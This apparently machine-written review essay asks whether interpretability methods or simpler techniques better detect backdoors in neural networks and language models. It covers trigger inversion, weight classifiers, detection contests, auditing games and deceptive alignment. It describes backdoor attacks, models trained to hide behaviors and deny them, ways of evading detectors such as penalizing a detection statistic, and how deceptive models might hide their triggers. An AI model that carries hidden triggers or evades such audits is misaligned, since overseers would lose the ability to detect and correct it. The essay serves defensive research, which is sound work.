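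Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so the method had found a trace of the trigger rather than the backdoor's mechanism. Still, deleting the recovered token from prompts lowered the average success rate from 100% to 5% in a test on six backdoors. An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it by penalizing the statistic during training, without weakening the backdoor.

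### Auditing models for hidden behavior

Some recent tests concern hidden behavior that has no trigger phrase. In 2025, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* described a blind game in which four teams investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams identified the objective. The teams had several techniques, including autoencoders, behavioral tests and analysis of the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

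In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured each tool's contribution separately. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and to deny it when asked. A few of the behaviors are close to backdoors, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with ordinary chat and one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the behavior.

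The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box tool in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

Sparse autoencoders did help in individual cases. For a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with autoencoder features, some of which concerned AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with either of two black-box tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one autoencoder feature represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked only general questions about coding. The agent (Claude Haiku 4.5) was partly responsible for that failure, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use such tools better.

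A newer type of autoencoder is meant to produce output that is easier to use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Agents with this tool did better than baselines at auditing an intentionally misaligned model. Šekrst and Geld object that a description could contain enough information for a good reconstruction and still misdescribe what the activation does. They accept interventions as a better test. In one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

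Sparse autoencoders don't seem worth the extra effort if the only aim is to classify inputs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes trained on autoencoder features with ordinary probes across many datasets and found that the autoencoder probes had no consistent advantage. For finding backdoors, the main appeal of autoencoders is that they can point to features nobody thought to label, but so far they have done this reliably only for toy backdoors.

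### Is a probe interpretability or supervised statistics?

Researchers usually classify probes as interpretability methods and spectral signatures as a defense. The TrojAI report puts its probes in a section on the interpretability of trojans, and Yu, Zhou and colleagues use a "Backdoor Probe" as the first part of a causal analysis in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. But Antoun and colleagues list activation statistics, including spectral signatures, with probes and circuit analysis as approaches to finding mechanisms.

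When triggered and clean activations are far apart, computing a vector from labels gives nearly the same result as using an algorithm that finds one without labels. It would be odd if that vector explained the model only when a researcher computed it from labels.

The labels give a probe's direction a meaning, "trigger present", while spectral signatures returns an unnamed direction. This is a better argument for distinguishing the two methods, but the researcher chose that name before training the probe, and it can be wrong. The TrojAI probes at the model's input had the same label as the later ones, but they were apparently detecting a single word.

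A probe can show where information appears in a model. By comparing layers and using false triggers, Reese and colleagues found that these models usually distinguish the full trigger from its last word by about the fourth layer. A person can understand this finding, and it could have turned out otherwise, so it meets the middle definition of interpretability. The same probe used as an alarm returns only a score, so it doesn't meet that definition. Spectral signatures could support a similar finding if someone computed them at every layer on labeled examples and recorded where the groups separated. The custom therefore reflects what researchers usually do with each method, which makes it a reasonable guide to their intentions but a poor way to classify the methods.

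| Method | What it reads | What it returns | Tested by intervening on the model? | Explains the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes in Reese and colleagues | Activations of labeled inputs | A score, and the layers where the trigger is detectable | No | No |
| Autoencoder features in Antoun and colleagues | Activations | Features that detect the trigger or control the language | Yes | In part |
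| Scanner in Bullwinkel and colleagues | Outputs and attention | Candidate triggers | No, only by changing the input | No |
| Weight statistic in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Weights | A token from the trigger | Yes, and the backdoor survived | No |

Only the work on Gaperon comes close to the narrow definition, though the researchers knew the trigger from the start. Its interventions show which features the language switch depends on, and the studies of attention heads describe what happens before and after. The Microsoft scanner and the weight statistic recovered unknown triggers most reliably. Both return text that a person can read and test, which meets the middle definition, but neither explains how the backdoor works.

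## Did interpretability lose to simpler methods at finding backdoors?

Sparse autoencoders have mostly failed to find unknown backdoors, while a scanner that relies largely on a model's outputs has succeeded. This fits a common complaint that interpretability does worse than simpler methods on practical tasks, though critics rarely base that complaint on backdoors.

### What the critics said

In 2023, Stephen Casper wrote in the same series as *EIS II* that interpretability research "has not been very good at producing competitive practical tools", and he blamed poor evaluation. To avoid picking on weak papers, he looked at every paper with "interpretability" in its title from NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference. There were four, and he thought none had tested its method on anything of practical value. He later made a similar complaint about mechanistic interpretability, saying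 it mostly explained small networks doing tasks that a person could easily write a program for.

Casper cited one result about backdoors, the benchmark in which no single method helped people identify the trigger even half the time. But the benchmark compared interpretability tools with each other, not with weight classifiers or other simpler ways of finding a backdoor. One of the worst tools was TABOR, a trigger inversion defense that Casper counted as an interpretability tool.

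Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, went further in the same year. He wrote that whatever job someone has in mind for interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". One of his examples was the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which measured how similar an image was to a list of forbidden concepts. He mentioned one backdoor defense, ABS, and cited its detection rate of around 90% as a sign that one possible use of interpretability had limited success, so he also treated a classic security tool as an interpretability method.

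The claim was still current in 2026. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, repeats it about attempts to use maps of a model's internals in practice, with lie detection as the example. The more specific claim that interpretability lost at finding backdoors is therefore mostly an inference from the general complaint and the results of contests that the critics didn't cite.

The published replies are mostly about interpretability in general too. Potts calls it unfair to say that the field hasn't led to improvements. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new way of visualizing networks to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for language models. But he concedes that he has no success story in safety. A researcher at Google DeepMind replied to Segerie that practical tasks are useful because they keep interpretability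 researchers honest, not necessarily because interpretability will beat the alternatives today.

Casper also set mechanistic researchers two challenges, because he thought they usually chose problems that suited their methods. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports that Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both. Their solutions are good evidence that mechanistic methods can work on problems their users didn't pick, but they don't show that these methods work better than others. In a later post, Casper wrote that interpretability had only just begun to produce competitive tools. His example was a study in which researchers taught skilled chess players new ideas taken from inside the chess program AlphaZero.

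### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

Mazeika and colleagues designed the backdoors in the 2022 contest to be hard to detect. They started from clean networks and added each backdoor by further training, with penalties that kept the result similar to a clean network. They also trained the networks to behave normally when an image contained the wrong trigger. Some triggers were patches of random pixels, and others were faint random patterns blended into the whole image.

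The contest had five tracks. In the first three, entrants had to detect backdoored networks, name target labels, and mark the location and shape of trigger patches. In the fourth, they built backdoored networks that existing detectors would miss. The fifth was a final round in which detectors faced networks built with one of the best methods from the fourth. For comparison, the organizers ran three published defenses:

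| Task | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ABS | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect backdoored networks (AUROC) | 0.737 | 0.634 | 0.629 | 0.9998 |
| Name the target label (accuracy) | 55.7% | 28.6% | 41.6% | 98.6% |
| Mark the trigger patch (overlap) | 6.6% | 5.5% | Not tested | 28.4% |
| Detect backdoored networks in the final round (AUROC) | 0.603 | 0.498 | 0.490 | 1.000 |

The team Exness won the detection track by fitting simple regression models to simple summary statistics of each layer's weights. This approach worked well on the networks for handwritten digits and for two collections of small photographs. The team IUB tied for first place in the final round with a more elaborate classifier that also worked directly on the weights.

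Simple weight statistics did far better than Neural Cleanse and ABS, which both reconstruct triggers. But MNTD, a meta-classifier, did worse than Neural Cleanse on every task, so trigger inversion was not the only approach that did badly. Trigger inversion also did much better when a team adapted it to the contest. The PurdueRutgers team combined two newer inversion methods and named the right label for 96.2% of networks, compared with 55.7% for Neural Cleanse. Its overlap score of 28.1% was more than four times that of Neural Cleanse. HRI, which won the tracks scored on these two measures, used trigger inversion as part of its approach, and so did Exness.

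The contest therefore compared old, general-purpose defenses with new methods that teams had tuned to these networks. This explains at least part of the gap between Neural Cleanse and the winners, regardless of which family of methods is better.

The fourth track gives another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the baselines. The best of the three published detectors used there had an AUROC of 0.941 on ordinary backdoored networks, and the winning attack cut this to 0.493, which is about chance. But in the final round, two teams detected every network built with the second-placed attack, even though all three published detectors did badly on it.

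Detection also went much better than reconstruction. Exness had an almost perfect detector, but its overlap score for trigger patches was only 11.1%. Even the winner scored only 28.4%, so its reconstructions were still a poor description of what the detectors had found.

Overlap is a harsh measure, though. If the real trigger is a 5-by-5 square and the prediction is the same square shifted two pixels right and two pixels down, the squares share 9 of the 41 pixels they cover together, so the score is only 22%. Mazeika and colleagues say the winner's predictions overlapped with the real trigger most of the time.

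A perfect score wouldn't have explained much either. Entrants only had to mark where the patch was, but the networks ignored patches with the wrong pattern. Someone who knew only the trigger's exact location and shape therefore couldn't have used that knowledge to change the network's answer, and would have failed Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual test.

### TrojAI's verdict

TrojAI ran for longer and covered many more kinds of model. Reese and colleagues conclude that two main detection strategies emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis was fast because it didn't require running the model on inputs. It worked best on small models, when the defender had other models for reference. It became much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant. Trigger inversion needed far more computation, but it was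 "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew.

This is bad evidence that interpretability lost to *simpler* methods. The winning strategy, trigger inversion, may itself count as interpretability, and even if it doesn't, it was the slower and more complicated of the two.

Neither strategy won everywhere. Huster and colleagues' linear weight classifier matched or beat its best rival in half the rounds they report. Methods also transferred badly between domains, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt an approach from images to text.

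Reese and colleagues don't declare a winner for today's large language models. They call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Their assessment is too pessimistic about triggers that are fixed phrases, which the Microsoft scanner often recovers, but it is fair for subtler triggers.

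### Two contests on language models

Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, which used language models, received an unusual amount of help. According to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), each model had 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs, and entrants had to find 800 of them. They were given the other 200 triggers, all the outputs, and the weights of both the backdoored model and the original.

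The top teams could make the models produce nearly all the outputs. Straznickas and colleagues, who won one of the two backdoor tracks, did this with a search that uses gradients to choose which tokens to change. Their official success rates were 97% and 98%. But no team's recall of the planted triggers exceeded 17%, and random inputs scored 14% to 16% because they happened to share some tokens with those triggers.

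To find out why the search kept finding the wrong strings, Straznickas and colleagues started it at known triggers and let it look for improvements. In one of the final models, the search moved away from about two-thirds of these triggers because nearby strings produced the output more reliably. A search for the most effective string will usually miss a planted trigger that is less effective than other strings.

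They also tried to work out mechanistically what the organizers had done to the models. The organizers had trained the models to resist standard searches, and that training also defeated the mechanistic attempt. This is the clearest failure of a mechanistic approach in these contests, but every other approach also failed to recover the planted triggers, so no simpler method beat it.

A separate contest in 2024 produced better reconstructions. For the contest, described in *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) trained five versions of the language model LLaMA-2 to refuse harmful requests and planted a secret string in each that made it comply. Entrants had to find strings that, when added to any request, made the answers as harmful as possible.

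The two best teams started by comparing the five models. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. All five models came from the same original, so their embeddings should have stayed similar, except for tokens that appeared unusually often in one model's training. The tokens of the secret string were likely to be among these. For models r and s, the winning team, TML, measured the distance

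‖vᵢʳ − vᵢˢ‖

between the two embeddings of each token i. It took the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances for each pair of models, and kept only those that were on the list in all four comparisons with the suspect model.

For four of the five models, this left between 33 and 62 candidates out of about 32,000 tokens. A list of 50 tokens allows only about 300 million five-token strings, compared with more than 10²² for the full vocabulary. TML then searched among the candidates by replacing one token at a time and keeping any change that made the answers more harmful.

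Krystof Mitka, who placed second, used a similar comparison and recovered one secret string, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly. For the same model, TML used a different search and submitted a string that worked better than the planted one and scored higher than Mitka's. TML's string shared no tokens with the planted one, so it didn't reveal what had been planted.

No entry relied solely on mechanistic interpretability. Rando and colleagues think it could help detect backdoors and explain how a model produces safe or harmful answers, but the contest provides no evidence for or against this.

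### Counting wins under each definition

The results look very different depending on where we draw the line around interpretability:

| Contest | Narrow: explains the computation | Middle: returns an understandable finding | Broad: gives any new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge, detection | No winning method qualifies | Mostly a loss: weight statistics won, though Exness also used some inversion | Both sides qualify |
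| 2022 challenge, labels and triggers | No winning method qualifies | A win: the top teams used inversion | Both sides qualify |
| TrojAI | Neither main strategy qualifies | A win on larger models, with losses in some rounds | Both sides qualify |
| 2023 challenge on language models | One team tried and failed | No winner: nobody reliably recovered the planted triggers | All entries qualify |
| 2024 contest on language models | No entry relied on it alone | A win, but its main rivals qualify too | All entries qualify |

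Under the narrow definition, interpretability barely competed in the contests, so it can't be said to have lost to simpler methods. Mazeika and colleagues don't describe any winning method that explains a network's computation. TrojAI's experiments with autoencoders and probes were part of the report's analysis of the program's models and detectors, not contest entries.

The absence of circuit analysis is still some evidence that it was not an easy way to find backdoors. Entrants wanted to win, several contests offered prize money, and the models' weights were available, so someone would probably have used it if it had been. But entrants also tend to start from methods with published code and a record of success on the same task, so their choices are better evidence of which tools were ready than of which could eventually work.

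Under the middle definition, the record is mixed. Trigger inversion did worse than weight statistics at detecting small backdoored networks, but it did well at identifying labels and locating triggers, and it came out ahead as TrojAI's models grew. Some of these wins need a caveat, because inversion meets the middle definition only when a person can learn something from the result. TML's replacement for "ILoveAppleJuice" lets someone predict what the model will do when a request ends with the replacement, but they can learn little else from it.

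Under the broad definition, even a weight classifier or a test-set score counts as interpretability. The claim that interpretability lost to simpler methods then has no content, because the simpler methods are interpretability methods too.

Changing definitions between contests can make the same results look like two losses for interpretability or like one win and no losses. A critic could use the middle definition for the 2022 detection track, where Neural Cleanse did badly, and the narrow one for TrojAI, so that interpretability lost to trigger inversion. A defender of interpretability could use the narrow definition for 2022, so that interpretability never entered, and the middle one for TrojAI, so that it won.

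People can change what they count as interpretability without meaning to. Potts writes that major innovations in AI came from careful analysis of networks, and that even informal, improvised analysis "is still interpretability work". But he doesn't count finding the causes of GPT-4o's sycophancy as a success for interpretability, because people did it by informal analysis and nobody used the field's more advanced methods. He isn't trying to flatter his field, since the narrower definition counts against it. By his broader definition, interpretability helped to fix GPT-4o.

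The remedy is to choose a definition of interpretability before looking at the results. Critics who say that mechanistic interpretability has yet to prove itself against backdoors are right under the narrow definition, but that definition excludes Neural Cleanse, so they can't also use its failures as evidence.

### Different information and different tasks

Even with a fixed definition, many comparisons between these tools are unfair because the tools were given different information. Neural Cleanse needs one suspect model and some clean images, while entrants in the 2022 detection track had 1,000 labeled networks to learn from. A company with one unusual model could therefore run Neural Cleanse but not Exness's detector.

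A detector that learns from labeled examples of an attack has an advantage over one that relies on general assumptions about attacks, though MNTD's poor results show that labels don't guarantee success.

The contests on language models gave entrants other advantages. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several models that started with identical embeddings and then trained on different poisoned data. Straznickas and colleagues point out that a defender is also unlikely to know the harmful outputs, some of the triggers and the original model's weights. Scores in both contests measure how well a tool works with this help. A tool that needs less help could score worse but be more useful outside the contest.

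The TrojAI probes and the trigger searches in the 2023 challenge had different tasks. The probes learned from examples of a known trigger and had to flag inputs containing it, while the searches had to recover the trigger itself. The probes' median AUROC of 0.993 and the searches' best recall of about 0.17 therefore don't show that probes are better at finding backdoors.

*What progress have we made on automated auditing*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes two backdoor-detection tasks. Its author considers it fairly easy to tell whether a particular input contains a trigger. One simple method is to fit a bell curve to the activations of normal inputs and flag any input whose activations would be very unlikely under it. It is much harder to find out whether a finished model has a backdoor without a triggered input to examine. Evidence that a simple method beats interpretability on the first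 task therefore doesn't show that it would do so on the second.

A similar problem arises when people cite Casper's own contest. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* distinguishes it from the Trojan Detection Challenges by its focus on triggers that people can interpret. The triggers in the 2022 challenge were random pixels, so it couldn't test how well a method helps people recognize something like a fork in a picture. Likewise, a task that requires naming the fork can't test what a weight classifier does well.

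### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody seems to have run a contest that could settle the question for backdoors. It would need at least the following:

1. The organizers decide which methods count as interpretability before anyone sees the results.
2. Every tool gets the same models, clean data, labeled examples and information about the attack. If one tool needs 1,000 labeled models, the organizers also report how it does with 50 and with none.
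3. Each task has its own score. A weight classifier that can't reconstruct triggers gets a blank on that task, and its detection score stands by itself.
4. The test includes kinds of backdoor that weren't in the training examples, as well as clean models with accidental flaws. TrojAI's round 13 showed how much a change in the test models can matter.
5. Attackers know about the detectors and try to evade them, and the defenders then get a chance to respond.
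6. The costs include preparation and human labor. MNTD checks a model in milliseconds, but only after hours of training, and a circuit analysis could take a researcher weeks.

The third condition leaves open how to score an explanation. Casper suggests testing whether a tool helps people predict what a model will do with new inputs, control the model by editing it, or replace it with a simpler system that does the same job. The first two tests would work well for backdoors. After using a tool, participants could try to write inputs that trigger the backdoor, including ones that differ from any the tool produced. They could also edit the model, and the organizers could measure how much the edit lowers the attack success rate and the accuracy on ordinary inputs.

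Such tests would reward a correct explanation without asking judges whether it sounds convincing. A simple method could also win. If people with a list of suspicious training examples removed more backdoors than people with a circuit diagram, the list would be the better tool for that job, even if it explained very little.

Auditing games, in which people look for a flaw that someone else has hidden in a model, already meet several of these conditions. In a comment on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called these games one of the best ways so far to test how useful different techniques are.

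Unlike that game, Sheshadri and colleagues' test separated the contributions of its tools, and black-box tools beat sparse autoencoders. This is better evidence for the critics than any of the backdoor contests, because the tools had the same task and the same user. It is still limited, because most of the hidden behaviors had no trigger. The result also applies only to autoencoders used by one AI agent, not to trigger inversion, which also meets the middle definition.

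### Are backdoors the right test?

Many interpretability researchers care about backdoors mainly as a stand-in for deceptive alignment, which they can't yet study directly. A deceptively aligned AI system behaves well during training because it has worked out that it is being trained, then pursues its own goals once it has the opportunity. Like a backdoor, this behavior stays hidden until the right conditions appear, although nobody plants it.

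Casper argues that, for someone debugging a finished model, detecting and fixing deception is almost the same technical problem as detecting and fixing backdoors. In both cases, the model misbehaves in response to something that is hard to find during development, and some part of the network must carry out the misbehavior. How the behavior got there matters less once the model is finished.

A commenter, Charlie Steiner, replied that many ways of finding backdoors wouldn't carry over:

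- Trigger inversion usually starts from a target, such as the label "7". There is no obvious equivalent for deception, because we don't know exactly what the deceptive behavior will look like.
- Meta-classifiers learn from many models with planted backdoors. This should work much less well for problems that arise on their own, and it would be very expensive for large models.
- Activation statistics look for inputs that the network processes in an unusual way. A deceptive model may deceive through the same reasoning that it uses for everything else.
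- A deceptive model might not change suddenly. It could be helpful whenever that is the best way to manage people and harmful whenever that works better, without any single trigger.

Casper agreed with much of this. He accepted that knowing what deception looks like is a problem, possibly the most important one, but considered it separate from diagnosing a model. He also agreed that training classifiers on many models would be hard to scale, and he added the point about gradual change to his post. So the two disagree less than they first appeared to. Both think the comparison works for a model that behaves well until it sees a specific sign and then behaves very differently, but Steiner doubts that deception will usually take this form.

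The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, reached a similar view mathematically. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor in which ordinary training takes the place of the attacker. ARC then studied a game in which a defender must tell whether a given input is the trigger. The trigger is a randomly chosen input, and the original and backdoored models disagree on only a tiny share ε of ordinary inputs.

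Let ε be the fraction of inputs on which the two original models disagree. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win if ε is small enough given the number of examples needed to learn that type of model. The defender trains several new models, each on a small sample of the suspect model's answers, and flags an input if their majority vote differs from the suspect model's answer. Suppose ε is one in a million and each new model learns from 1,000 random inputs. The chance that a given sample includes an input on which the original models disagree is only about 0.1%, so the new models will almost always learn the normal behavior.

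This defense can work without the defender understanding anything about the network. But ARC thinks it is unlikely to work on deceptive alignment, which differs from backdoors in two ways. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about when it is safe to misbehave, so it isn't random. And if ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, training a new model could produce another.

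Trigger inversion has a different weakness, which is that some triggers are too hard to compute. In an old thought experiment, a deceptive model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody has been able to factor. The model can easily check the factors by multiplying them, but a defender searching for the trigger would have to factor the number. Casper suggests changing the model's activations instead, so that it behaves as if it had seen the factors. ABS does something like this on a small scale when it changes a neuron's activation without finding an input that causes the change. Changing activations requires access to the network's internals, but not necessarily an explanation of them.

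Steiner's objections apply most strongly to the contest wins of weight classifiers, which need example models to learn from, because nobody has a large collection of models that became deceptive on their own. Researchers could train models to deceive and use those as examples, but the classifier might then learn to detect traces of that training instead of deception. The objections apply somewhat less to trigger inversion if the defender can specify what misbehavior to look for and a search can find the trigger.

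The contests may also underestimate mechanistic methods. A model can respond to a fixed phrase using very little of its network, whereas Casper expects a deceptive model to use a good deal of it to plan and carry out its change in behavior. If he is right, mechanistic methods would have more to find. But none of these contests tested such a model, so a critic can reasonably answer that the methods should first find the simpler planted behavior.
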